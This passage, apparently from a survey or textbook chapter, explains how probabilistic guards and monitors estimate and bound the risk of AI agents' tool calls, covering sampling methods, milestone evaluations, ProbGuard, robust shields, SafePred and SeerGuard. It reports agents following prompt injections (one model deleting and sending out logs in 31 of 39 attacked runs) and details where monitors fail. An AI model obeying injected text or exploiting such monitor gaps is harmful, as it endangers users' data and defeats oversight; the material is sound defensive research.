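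Kearns, Mansour and Ng designed an algorithm called sparse sampling for environments that are too large to list but easy to simulate. From the current state, it tries every action and draws a fixed number C of outcomes for each. It repeats this from each state it reaches, down to the horizon, and then works backwards as in the exact recursion, averaging over the C samples instead of using the exact probabilities. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of states. This makes it attractive for a tool such as web search, which can return millions of different pages.

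The tree still grows exponentially with the horizon. With 10 actions and C = 20, every state has 200 sampled successors. Checking one proposed first action with H = 5 therefore requires simulating 20 × 200^4 paths, or 32 billion. Exact enumeration needs only 2.43 million paths in the example with 3 outcomes per call. Sparse sampling is therefore worthwhile only when calls have many more than 3 outcomes.

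Reducing C saves work but introduces an error whose direction depends on what the guard computes. If the guard estimates the risk of the worst continuation, it takes a maximum over noisy estimates, which tends to be too high and causes false alarms. For the best continuation it takes a minimum, which tends to be too low, so it misses violations. Suppose each of 10 available actions has a true risk of 0.1, and the guard samples each action five times. Each action has a 59% chance of showing no violations, so at least one almost certainly will, and the guard will wrongly estimate that a risk-free continuation exists.

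### Tools that cannot be reset

Every rollout needs a fresh copy of the starting state. A developer can copy a folder or a database, but not a bank, a colleague or somebody else's website. The sandbox needs stand-ins for these, such as a mock payment service that moves no money, or a language model that imitates the missing service.

Running more rollouts does not correct for an inaccurate simulated environment. If the sandbox's mail server accepts forwarding rules but never forwards anything, none of the 2,995 rollouts will show a violation after the agent creates one. The bound of 0.001 then holds only for the sandbox, and the risk for the real account is several hundred times higher.

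Delayed effects cause a similar problem. An active forwarding rule leaks nothing until mail arrives, so the sandbox has to generate incoming mail at a realistic rate or wait as long as the real account would.

### Violations too rare to observe

Even with a perfect sandbox, plain sampling requires too many runs when a violation is very rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that measuring a probability of 10^−9 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 10^11 runs. A small probability can still matter because a developer may deploy the same agent to millions of users.

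Importance sampling gets around this by running an altered agent that misbehaves more often and then correcting for the alteration. If the original agent produces a run y with probability p(y) and the altered agent produces it with probability q(y), each violation counts as p(y) / q(y) instead of 1:

Estimated risk = (1/n) × Σ p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ), where the sum runs over the rollouts that end in a violation

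Suppose the mail assistant creates a forwarding rule in one run out of 1,000 and then leaves it active for four steps, during which the chance of a leak is 0.59. The risk of a leak per run is 0.001 × 0.59, or 0.00059. An altered assistant that creates the rule in half of its runs leaks in about 295 runs out of 1,000. Weighting each leak by 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 corrects for the more frequent rule creation and again gives an estimate of 0.00059. Reaching the same precision with the original assistant would take about 700,000 runs.

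The agent is difficult to alter in the right way. Angell and colleagues add a vector to the model's internal activations, computed from the average difference between unsafe and safe examples. To keep the altered model close to the original, they either mix the two models' predictions or switch back to the original after the first few word fragments. Their method matched the estimates from plain sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10^−4.

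Yang and colleagues instead retrain the model to make the violation more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. For events with probabilities between 10^−7 and 10^−9, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the training. The estimates are still rough, though. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than 10^−7 were within a factor of about 16 of the true value on average.

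The events in this test were also simple. In most cases, the model had to produce a particular word fragment somewhere in a text of at most 50 fragments, because Yang and colleagues needed events whose true probability they could calculate independently. The models were small, with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. An agent's run is far longer, and the weight p(y) / q(y) is a product with one factor for every fragment the agent writes, so small differences between the two models multiply until a few rollouts dominate the estimate. Calculating the weights also requires the probabilities that both models assign to each fragment, which providers of closed models may not disclose.

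An importance-sampling estimate can be far too low without any sign of error. Suppose the assistant sometimes leaks mail through a forwarding rule and sometimes by sharing a folder, but the altered version differs only in creating rules more often. The rollouts then contain many leaks with similar weights, so the estimate looks reliable even though the folder leaks are missing. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights cannot be used to confirm that the sample covers routes they have not observed.

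Nazeri and colleagues offer a bound that avoids this uncertainty. They treat a model's possible answers to one prompt as a tree in which every branch adds a word fragment with a known probability. A search guided by the model's activations expands the branches that seem most likely to turn harmful. Once a partial answer is harmful, every continuation of it counts as harmful too, so the program adds the probability of that whole branch to a running total. Any harmful answers the search misses would only add to this total, so it is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, and it holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence.

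In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 word fragments, plain sampling found no harmful answer and put an upper bound of 0.052 on the probability of one. The tree search proved that the probability was at least 4 × 10^−7, so the two bounds are five orders of magnitude apart. A guard could use such a lower bound to justify blocking an action but not permitting one, because an action with a lower bound of zero may still be dangerous.

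### Splitting a run into milestones

A third way to reach rare events is to divide the run into stages. If a violation requires the agent to pass several intermediate points in order, its probability is the product of the probabilities of getting from each point to the next. The guard saves the states in which rollouts reach the first point, starts new rollouts from those states, and repeats this at each later point. Statisticians call this splitting. *SCARCE* (2026) traces a closely related method, subset simulation, to structural engineers, who have long used it to estimate small failure probabilities.

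Suppose a violation has a probability of one in a million and six stages lead to it, each with a probability of 0.1 once the previous stage has been reached. Estimating each stage with 1,000 rollouts takes 6,000 in total and gives a standard error of about 23% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about 18 million rollouts for the same precision.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities use a variant in which they prepare the intermediate states by hand. For example, to test whether an agent could set up its own server, they might start the agent with an account already open, and then with the server already rented. The agent often fails every test. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, call a record of only failures a clean sheet and work out what it implies about an agent that can keep trying.

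Their model has k milestones that the agent must pass in order and a budget of B attempts, where one attempt means one try at one milestone. If every milestone has the same small success probability p, the risk depends mainly on what a failure erases:

- If a failure erases all progress, the agent needs k successes in a row. Such a streak can end at B − k + 1 different attempts and has probability p^k each time, so the risk is about B × p^k.
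- If the agent keeps all its progress, any k of the B attempts can be the successful ones. The risk is about (Bp)^k / k!.

The first approximation requires Bp^k to be small, and the second requires Bp to be small. With k = 4, p = 0.001 and B = 100, the risk is about 10^−10 in the first case and about 4 × 10^−6 in the second, roughly 40,000 times as high.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply the model to a published record from 2024. In a task with four milestones, two Gemini models failed all 10 unguided runs at every milestone. To find how many attempts this record can cover, they consider every combination of success probabilities that gives 40 failures at least a 2.5% chance. If all four probabilities are equal, the highest value is p = 1 − 40^(−1/40), or 0.088. When a failure erases all progress, the risk is at most (B − 3) × 0.088^4, which is below 1% up to B = 169 attempts. When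 the agent keeps its progress, the probability of at least four successes is below 1% for 10 attempts but above 1% for 11.

| What a failure erases | Budget certified at a 1% risk limit, with 97.5% confidence |
|---|---|
| All progress | 169 attempts by the analytic bound |
| All progress | 185 attempts by a computer-assisted proof |
| All progress, counting complete trials | 166 trials |
| Nothing | 10 attempts |

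A complete trial runs from the start to the first failure or to the end of the task, so it can use up several attempts.

Many real tasks fall between these extremes, because some milestones save progress and others don't. The difference in the number of tests needed at the two extremes grows with the agent's budget of attempts. For four milestones, a risk limit of 0.0001 and a budget of a million attempts, about 1,200 failed tests are enough if a failure erases all progress, but 16 million are necessary if it erases none. When the risk is small, evaluators should spend hardly any tests on a stretch between two save points that the agent will almost certainly pass within its budget, and divide the rest equally among the remaining milestones.

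The result means that a guard can't rely on refusing calls alone. An agent that has gained a password or write access keeps it after the guard blocks a call, and can use it when it tries again. If the developer revokes the access and restarts the agent from a clean state after each blocked attempt, the same test record covers many more attempts.

All these figures depend on an assumption that the tests do not check. The success probability measured from a prepared state must be at least as high as the agent's success probability at that milestone in deployment, whatever has happened before. An agent can violate this assumption by learning from its failures or by reaching a milestone in a more favourable state than the evaluators prepared. The model also excludes any route that skips a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Højmark and colleagues that milestone-based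 estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

Averaging over many tests is not enough to satisfy the assumption either. Suppose one system in 20 has an administrator password in a shared folder, and this password lets an agent pass both milestones of a two-step attack. Separate tests on randomly chosen systems succeed 5% of the time at each milestone, and multiplying these rates gives an estimated risk of 0.25% for the whole attack. But an agent that passes the first milestone has the password and will also pass the second, so the actual risk is 5%.

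## Can transition probabilities be learned from an agent's logs?

A guard that relies on rollouts has to run new ones for every check. Most developers already have logs of their agents' ordinary work, and estimating risk from these takes less computation. A developer can turn each logged run into a sequence of abstract states, count how often one state follows another, and use the frequencies as transition probabilities in the recursion from the first section. The guard can then look up each state's risk in a stored table.

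These counts are easy to misread because a change of state depends on both the agent's choice of action and the environment's response. A table that records only states combines the two, while one that also records the action describes only how the environment responds, not what the agent will do.

### One table for the agent and its environment

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) counts transitions between states without separating them by action. The result is a Markov chain, a Markov decision process without the choice of action, so each state has a single distribution over next states. In one example, a household robot must not stay out of the kitchen for more than a set time while the stove is on. The state records whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Of 184 transitions that start with the robot in the kitchen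 and the stove off, 31 lead to a state with the stove on, so the estimated probability of this change is about 17%.

If the logs never show a transition, its raw frequency is zero, and the chain treats it as impossible. Laplace smoothing avoids this by adding a small constant α to the count of every valid transition:

P(s′ | s) = (n(s, s′) + α) / (n(s) + m × α)

Here n(s) is the number of logged transitions out of state s, n(s, s′) is the number that lead to s′, and m is the number of valid next states. Wang and colleagues set α = 1. If the logs contain 9 transitions out of a state with three valid next states, a valid next state that never followed it in the logs gets a probability of 1/12. An engineer decides which transitions are valid, and would rule out, for example, a car reaching its destination after a collision.

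At each decision, the monitor determines the current abstract state and finds the probability that the run never enters the unsafe set. It intervenes if this probability is below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter. Suppose the robot plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on, its probability of staying safe is 0.86, and θ is 0.9. ProbGuard adds a warning to the language model's prompt with the rule, the current state and the transition that makes a violation likely. The warning does not block the action, but a developer can configure the monitor to halt the run instead.

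The standard query has no step limit, although Wang and colleagues also allow a limited one. An unlimited query is useful only if runs can end safely. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) builds a similar chain with five risk levels from 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet. In this model, exposure to sensitive data can only increase and every state eventually leads to a violation with probability 1, so the paper computes the risk over a fixed number of steps.

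### Warning times in a driving simulator

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on Apollo, an autonomous driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten control logic and contains no language model. They learned each chain from 30 runs of one scenario. For traffic laws that set a deadline, such as stopping within 10 seconds at a yellow light, they added a countdown to the state. The car enters the unsafe set if the countdown runs out.

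The table shows how many seconds before the violation the monitor gave its first warning, on average.

| Scenario | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stopping at a red light, A | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Stopping at a red light, B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Stopping at a red light, C | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Avoiding a collision, A | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
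| Avoiding a collision, B | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Yielding in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarm rate on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The monitor warned before the violation in every scenario. But the longest warning time, 38.66 seconds, comes from a threshold at which the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run, so alarms at that threshold can't distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones. At θ = 0.3, which caused no false alarms, the warning came less than a second before the violation in three of the seven scenarios. Each check took about 0.1 seconds, which is longer than the 0.01-second warning time in one of the red-light scenarios.

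### Re-prompting and halting a household agent

For the household tests, Wang and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-4o-mini on simulated tasks from the benchmark SafeAgentBench. They again learned each chain from 30 runs per task.

Halting reduces violations even if the monitor cannot predict anything, because a run that never starts cannot cause harm. For comparison, the last column of the table therefore gives the unsafe rate that would result from cancelling runs at random until the completion rate fell to the same level.

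| Intervention | Unsafe runs (%) | Completed tasks (%) | Unsafe runs with random cancellation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63 | 59.38 | – |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.17 | 48.96 | 33.5 |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.35 | 41.14 | 28.1 |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.20 | 20.31 | 13.9 |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.60 | 10.42 | 7.1 |
| Re-prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07 | 47.74 | 32.7 |

Halting at θ = 0.9 cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but at least 87% of the runs ended with neither a violation nor a completed task. Cancelling runs at random would have achieved most of that reduction. Re-prompting cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the baseline completion rate, which is far better than random cancellation. Some of this benefit may come from reminding the model of the safety rule, which could help even without a prediction. The test did not compare ProbGuard with reminders at fixed intervals.

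With stored values, the check took 5 to 8 milliseconds per decision for small models and less than 50 milliseconds for a model with 32 states. Computing a probability from scratch took 430 milliseconds on average.

### Why the sample bound is impractical in driving

Wang and colleagues also calculate how many logged runs would be enough to bring the estimated probability within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence. For the household tasks, the number ranges from 530 to about 100,000, far more than the 30 runs they used. For driving, it is more than anyone could collect.

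The reason is that the driving chains rarely change state. Suppose that at each step a car crashes with probability p, arrives safely with probability q, and otherwise stays in the same abstract state. The probability that it eventually crashes is p / (p + q). If p and q are both 0.00001, this is 1/2. Overestimating p by 0.00001 raises the result to 2/3, an error of about 0.17.

In the learned driving chains, the probability of staying in the same state exceeded 99.9%, and the probabilities of moving between states were below 0.00001. The conditioning number, which measures how much the chain can amplify errors, was between 10^7 and 10^8. The required number of visits to each state grows with the square of the conditioning number, so even a value of 10^7 multiplies the required visits by about 10^14.

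For driving, Wang and colleagues therefore use raw frequencies without smoothing. This reduces the requirement to between 185 and 1,016 runs. However, the guarantee then covers only the property the monitor checks, and it depends on the assumption that transitions missing from the logs never happen. The driving tests have too few runs to meet even this lower requirement. Wang and colleagues present them as evidence that the warnings are useful, not as a certification of the models.

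### When the logs describe a different agent

The probabilities ProbGuard learns describe the agent that produced the logs, even though Wang and colleagues call the method policy-agnostic because it does not need to know how the agent chooses its actions. In the mail example, suppose the logged assistant removes an active forwarding rule with probability 0.5 per step. A chain learned from its logs gives a risk of 0.32. If a prompt injection stops the removals, the true risk rises to 0.59, but the chain still gives 0.32. The same problem arises when a developer replaces the language model and keeps the old probabilities.

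Pooling different types of task in one table also distorts the probabilities. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's pooled table, an agent at "mild" risk had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, but one at "critical" risk had only a 30% chance. The "mild" states came disproportionately from communication and research tasks, where every run ended in a violation. With a separate table for each type of task, the chance of a violation from "mild" was 85% in these tasks and below 5% in system administration.

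A monitor with separate tables detected 94.7% of the violations in 72 test runs, with a false alarm rate of 11.8%. But the type of task alone predicts violations about as well. All 100 runs of communication tasks and 80 of the 100 runs of data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 other runs. A rule that flagged every communication or data-handling task before the agent did anything would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and raise false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor's detection rate is therefore weak evidence that the transition probabilities help.

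### Learning only the environment's response

Baheri and Wei count next states separately for each pair of state and action. Their guard does not estimate what the agent will do. It takes the worst case over all permitted actions, as described in the first section, and also over all transition tables that the logs cannot exclude. The horizon H is the whole length of a task. The method has five steps:

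1. An engineer chooses the facts and the types of action, and lists every state to which each action can lead.
2. Before anyone looks at the logs, the engineer fixes a number n of observations for each pair of state and action. The program uses exactly the first n and discards the rest.
3. The program computes the frequencies and surrounds each estimated distribution with a confidence set.
4. It calculates the worst-case risk over these sets.
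5. It removes permissions one at a time until the risk from the starting state is within a chosen budget.

Step 2 prevents a bias that arises when the number of observations depends on their outcomes. For example, if an agent stops using a tool after its first failure, the last observation of that tool is always a failure. A standard confidence bound assumes a fixed sample size, so it can be invalid when computed from however many observations the log contains.

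The confidence set contains every distribution over the listed successors whose total difference from the observed frequencies is at most β. The total difference, known as the L1 distance, is the sum of the absolute differences over all successors. The radius is:

β = √((2/n) × ln((2^m − 2) × R / δ))

Here m is the number of listed successors, R is the number of pairs with more than one possible successor, and δ is the accepted probability that at least one of the sets does not contain the true distribution. Baheri and Wei use δ = 0.05.

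The recursion then takes two maxima:

V(k, s) = max over permitted actions a of [max over distributions q in the set for (s, a) of Σ q(s′) × V(k − 1, s′)]

The inner maximum is easy to compute. Moving a probability of x from one successor to another changes the L1 distance by 2x, so the program moves up to β/2 of probability from the least dangerous successors to the most dangerous ones.

In the mail example, two pairs have an uncertain result, both with the rule active. If 1,000 observations of each pair show leaks in exactly 20% of cases, β is about 0.094, and the recursion uses a leak rate of 0.247. The upper bound on the risk of leaving the rule active for four steps is then 0.68, compared with a true risk of 0.59. With 100 observations of each pair the bound is 0.82, and with 10,000 it is 0.62, so more data bring it closer to the true risk. The bound can be too low only if a confidence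 set has missed the true distribution.

If a pair has fewer than n observations, its confidence set contains every distribution over the listed successors. The recursion then treats the most dangerous successor as certain. The guard therefore blocks a rarely seen action that could lead to harm, even if the logs contain no violations. It can still permit a rarely seen action whose listed successors are all safe.

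Baheri and Wei prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the collection of the logs, no agent behind the guard has a higher risk than the computed value, so a developer can replace the language model without repeating the calculation. The developer can also use the same logs to choose the permissions and to certify them, because the confidence sets describe the environment and do not depend on the permissions.

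The guarantee requires complete lists of successors, a safe stop from every state that is not yet unsafe, and an environment that responds the same way whichever agent acts. This last condition can fail when the environment includes people. Suppose the transition model has a single action type for asking a colleague for approval. A more persuasive language model may get approval more often, so the old probabilities would no longer apply. The engineer would have to include the relevant differences between messages in the action types or the state.

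### Testing the certificate on a grid

Baheri and Wei first tested the method in an environment whose true probabilities they knew. An agent moves across a 7 × 7 grid towards the opposite corner. The central 3 × 3 block is unsafe, and each move slips with probability 0.16. A task lasts up to 16 steps. Without a guard, the worst possible agent enters the unsafe block almost every time.

From 12,000 logged episodes, the program built a guard with a certified risk of at most 0.072. The exact worst-case risk was 0.009. An adversary that always chose the most dangerous permitted action entered the block in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes, which agrees with the exact value. Baheri and Wei also drew 100 independent sets of logs at each of two sizes and built a new guard from each set. The true risk never exceeded the guard's certified bound or the budget of 0.10.

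The certificate is conservative by a factor of eight, and this restricts the agent. The guard forbade about half of all relevant state-action pairs. It would have forbidden about a quarter if the program could have used all the logged observations instead of the first n for each pair. The original guard's certified risk fell to 0.023 when recomputed from 120,000 episodes.

### Hazards that never appear in the logs

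The second environment is a simulated file system with six actions: read, change permissions, write, delete, send and halt. Four facts describe the state, including whether the agent is in a protected directory and whether it has received confirmation for a change. The agent causes harm if it gains access to the protected directory before confirmation and then writes or deletes there. It also causes harm if it deletes something elsewhere and then sends a message.

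The logs come from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that never takes either route. Baheri and Wei built five guards from these logs and tested each against an adversary, repeating the process 200 times.

| Guard | Certified risk | Adversary's success rate | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw frequencies, treated as exact | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Certificate for the logged agent only | 0 | 100% | 0% |
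| Forbid pairs seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Robust recursion | 0 | 0% | 4.2% |

Because the harmful transitions are missing from the logs, raw frequencies give them a probability of zero. The resulting guard certifies zero risk, but the adversary causes harm every time. The certificate for the logged agent is correct for that scripted agent, but it fails against the adversary, which behaves differently. The robust guard stops the adversary by forbidding only 4 of the 96 pairs, and a competent agent still succeeds in 99% of its tasks.

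The robust guard accounts for the hazards only because the engineer listed the harmful states as possible successors. If the engineer had left them out, more logs of normal work would not have corrected the mistake. The certified risk of zero also suggests that the probabilities had little effect on the result of this test. A search over possible transitions, which needs no logs, would probably have produced a similar guard.

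### Seven agents behind one guard

Baheri and Wei then placed seven agents behind the file-system guard without rebuilding the guard. One was the scripted agent, and the other six came from running three open Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, at two randomness settings each. Each agent ran 150 episodes, 39 of which contained a prompt injection that told it to delete the production logs and send them out.

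Without the guard, the unsafe rate ranged from zero to 84.7%. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes had an unsafe outcome. At 95% confidence, this puts each agent's unsafe rate with the guard at no more than 2%, and the average across agents at no more than 0.29%. These limits apply to the tested mix of episodes and attacks, but the theorem also covers other attacks if its assumptions hold.

At the less random setting, the 7-billion-parameter model followed the injected instructions in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes without the guard. The guard blocked the injected deletion in all 39 and blocked nothing else, so the model completed the same share of tasks as it did without the guard (55.3%). The 3-billion-parameter model's completion rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% with the guard. This model tended to change permissions before getting confirmation, and when the guard blocked the call and let it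 try again, it often went back for the confirmation. The smallest model completed no tasks at this setting, with or without the guard.

The experiment supports the claim that one guard can protect different agents, including agents under attack. But Baheri and Wei built both environments themselves, and the state spaces are tiny. The language models only had to reply with the name of one tool, so the test does not address the problem of free text in arguments. Listing every possible successor is also easier for six simulated actions than for a real mail server or website.

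### The price of a missing fact

Both methods assume that the abstract state contains everything relevant from the past. Wang and colleagues list this assumption as a threat to validity and note that their sample bound does not cover errors caused by a poor choice of facts. Baheri and Wei calculate how large the effect of such an error can be.

Let η be the largest L1 distance between the next-state distributions that two different histories can produce for the same abstract state and action. If the Markov assumption holds, η is zero. Otherwise, the program can restore the guarantee by enlarging every confidence set by η, which raises the certified risk by at most H × η / 2.

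In the simplified mail example without the fact "rule active", the probability of a leak in the next step is either 0 or 0.2, depending on the history, so η is 0.4. Averaged frequencies gave a leak rate of 0.01 and a risk of 0.039 over four steps. The correction enlarges the set by 0.4, which raises the leak rate to 0.21 and the risk to 0.61. This covers the true risk of 0.59 but causes false alarms again.

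Even a small η can use up the risk budget over a long task. In the file-system test, which had 10 steps and a budget of 0.05, an η of 0.01 could be enough.

Logs can reveal some violations of the Markov assumption. For each pair of state and action, Baheri and Wei tested whether the distribution of next states depended on the previous state. They found no dependence in the 160 testable pairs on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they deleted the fact recording confirmation, they found a dependence in 4 of 7 pairs.

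A clean result does not prove that the assumption holds:

- The test covers only pairs with enough observations, so it says nothing about actions that the logged agent never took.
- It looks only one state back. A dependence on something that happened ten steps earlier may go unnoticed.
- Looking further back requires much more data. When Baheri and Wei added the previous action to the comparison, no pair on the grid had enough observations left to test.
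- The measured distance is too noisy to confirm a small η. In the file system it was 0.08, but randomly shuffled data can produce values up to about 0.20.

If the test finds a missing fact, the developer should add it and certify the new guard with separate logs. The developer can choose the permissions after seeing the data without losing the guarantee, but must choose the facts beforehand.

Dhodapkar and Pishori's logs failed a similar test (p < 0.001). Their chain predicted the next risk level correctly in 75.3% of cases from the current level alone, 81.6% with one earlier level and 83.6% with two. They kept the version that uses only the current level, because adding one earlier level changed neither the number of violations the monitor detected nor the number of false alarms. This is weak evidence that ignoring earlier levels is harmless, because the type of task alone gives nearly the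 same detection rate.

None of these tests can detect incorrect facts. A language model labelled 15% of the steps in Dhodapkar and Pishori's logs, and their classifier could not determine whether the text of an email contained private data. Ray points out that a certificate of this kind holds relative to fixed facts or stated statistical assumptions. It does not show that the agent's behaviour is safe in every sense people might care about.

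### Robust shields in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning face the same shortage of data. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) also build a shield from a fixed set of logs. They estimate a range for each transition probability, assume the least favourable values, and use the shield to restrict which policies a program can learn from the same logs. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In their largest test, a small Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of policies learned with the shield performed better than the average policy learned without it. Their method also requires a complete list of possible transitions, and it ignores risk that the agent has already taken.

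*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) limits the risk of the whole run. Its shield tracks a violation budget, the probability of a violation that is still permitted. With each action, the agent also proposes a budget for each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if the average of these budgets, weighted by the least favourable transition probabilities, stays within the current budget. Relative to the learned model, the shield permits exactly the safe policies. In the paper's experiments, an existing shield that treated estimated probabilities as exact sometimes allowed too much risk.

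This is compatible with the proof by Heck and colleagues that no guard can both guarantee a total limit and leave every compliant agent alone, because here the agent declares its risk budgets in advance. In their two-state example, where the permitted probability of ruin is 0.5, an agent can assign a budget of 1 to one state and 0 to the other if both are equally likely. This gives the shield advance notice of where the agent intends to take the risk. A language model does not normally provide such a declaration with its tool calls, so a developer would have to add a component that does.

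A guard can also block the actions that would produce the data to improve it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes this problem for a shield that updates its probabilities while the agent learns. At first, the shield cannot distinguish dangerous actions from those it has little data about. If it blocks both, the agent never tries the harmless ones, so their estimates never improve. In one simulated environment, cautious estimates made behaviour less safe because the shield kept the agent on a familiar but risky route.

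To collect data on actions it would otherwise block, the adaptive shield chooses a completely random action 5% of the time. That is acceptable in a simulation, but not for an agent that can delete files or transfer money. After deployment, Baheri and Wei's guard also gets no new data on the rarely seen actions it blocks. A developer who wants to permit such an action first has to test it in a sandbox, and the resulting frequencies are only as accurate as the sandbox's simulation of the real environment.

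## Can a language model predict the consequences of an action?

Baheri and Wei's guard relies on a complete list of the states that each action may lead to. Nobody can write such a list for web pages, email threads or the output of terminal commands, because these can contain any text. A language model can often describe what a command will do without such a list, because its training text includes manuals, error reports and forum posts about what went wrong. A trained model that predicts the consequences of an action is called a world model.

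A language model's prediction of an action's consequences comes with no guarantee and can be wrong in either direction by an unknown amount. By contrast, an over-approximation can err only by raising false alarms, and an estimate from a set of rollouts has a known margin of error. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the model's predictions are good enough for a guard.

Two earlier systems used language models to predict the consequences of actions, but for other purposes. ToolEmu (2023) let a language model imitate the results of tool calls so that developers could test agents without connecting real tools. WebDreamer (2024) had a model describe the likely results of several actions on a website and score them, to help the agent complete its task.

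### Three kinds of prediction

Guards based on world models differ in what they predict:

- **Direct judgment:** the model reads the current state and the proposed action, and states at once whether harm may follow, now or later. It describes no states in between.
- **Imagined continuation:** the model describes the next state, then the agent's next action, then the state after that, up to the horizon. This is a rollout with a language model in place of the sandbox.
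- **Compressed prediction:** a small neural network summarises the run so far as a fixed number of values, computes how the proposed action would change them, and converts the result into a risk score. It produces no text.

An imagined continuation covers a definite number of steps and shows where the violation would occur, so a person can check it. Asking the model directly whether an action will lead to a violation later takes only one call, but "later" could mean two steps or two hundred. Compressed prediction is the fastest of the three methods and the hardest to inspect.

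### How errors grow along an imagined run

Suppose a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.95, and its errors are independent. It then predicts all ten steps of a ten-step sequence correctly with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. To raise that probability to 0.95, the model would need to predict each step correctly with probability of about 0.995.

Real errors may do less damage than this because they may cluster. For example, the model might always fail with one unfamiliar tool and never with the others. If one run in 20 uses only that tool, the model predicts 95% of individual steps correctly, and 95% of its ten-step predictions are correct throughout. Many errors also don't matter for safety. A model that gets the wording of a web page wrong may still predict correctly that the next click publishes a document.

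Prediction errors may do more damage when a model looks several steps ahead. After one wrong prediction, the model continues from a state that will never occur, so its accuracy on real states no longer applies. The model also has to predict the agent's later actions, which depend on text that the agent hasn't read yet. Average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. If 5% of steps are violations, a model that never predicts a violation is right 95% of the time but misses all of them.

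### SafePred: one judgment for now and later

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) chose direct judgment because they consider multi-step predictions unreliable where an attacker can insert text at any stage. Their guard protects agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. In a case they observed, an agent that had to get a project's code running changed the system-wide Python version instead of creating a separate environment. The code ran, but the change broke the package manager and other services that relied on the old version.

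Before each action, SafePred gives a language model the contents of the screen, the task, the safety policies, up to seven recent steps, the agent's plan and the proposed action. In a single response, the model produces:

1. the immediate changes to the interface;
2. the long-term effect, such as an irreversible change or an obstacle to later steps;
3. the policies that the action would violate;
4. advice on a safer way to continue.

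A fixed rule turns the violations into a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent receives the advice, revises its plan and proposes another action. One of the policies requires every action to contribute to the task, so the guard also stops pointless repetition and faulty repairs. Agents may complete more tasks with SafePred partly for this reason.

Chen and colleagues tested the guard on 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work, and on 84 prompt-injection tasks from WASP, a benchmark for web agents. GPT-4o was the agent and Qwen3-Max the predictor. They mainly compared the guard with HarmonyGuard, which also gives corrective feedback but judges only the agent's current output.

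| Guard | OS-Harm: compliant (%) | OS-Harm: completed (%) | WASP: compliant (%) | WASP: completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| General safety prompt | 95.0 | 16.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

Most of this improvement concerns short-term risks, and the paper classifies every prompt injection as short-term. Only 44 OS-Harm tasks count as long-term, and these are 22 tasks plus a variant of each. Without a guard, the agent complied with the policies in 41 of the 44, and SafePred raised the number to 44. When Chen and colleagues removed the long-term part of the prediction, compliance fell back to 41. The evidence that SafePred predicts delayed harm therefore rests on three tasks. A general safety prompt also raised compliance to 44, but the agent then completed only one task.

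The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on the 44 long-term tasks as 35%, but this is the same as the overall rate, and no whole number of tasks out of 44 rounds to 35%. The other results imply that the agent completed 11 of these tasks with SafePred and 10 without a guard.

A separate test measured only how accurately guards labelled the individual steps of recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred labelled 90.6% correctly and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. The much larger difference in completed WASP tasks probably comes more from the advice SafePred gives after a refusal than from better detection.

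SafePred raised average token use per OS-Harm task from about 133,000 to 248,000 and almost tripled the running time. HarmonyGuard took as long but used only 159,000 tokens. To reduce the overhead, Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on larger models' predictions. With this smaller predictor, compliance was 94% and completion was 23%, but its training examples also came from OS-Harm.

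### SeerGuard: describing the next screen

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for agents that operate a phone. The guard first screens the user's instruction and refuses openly harmful requests. Then, before every tap or text entry, a model reads the screenshot and the proposed action, predicts the next screen in words, and labels the action safe or unsafe. If the model labels the action unsafe, the guard ends the task.

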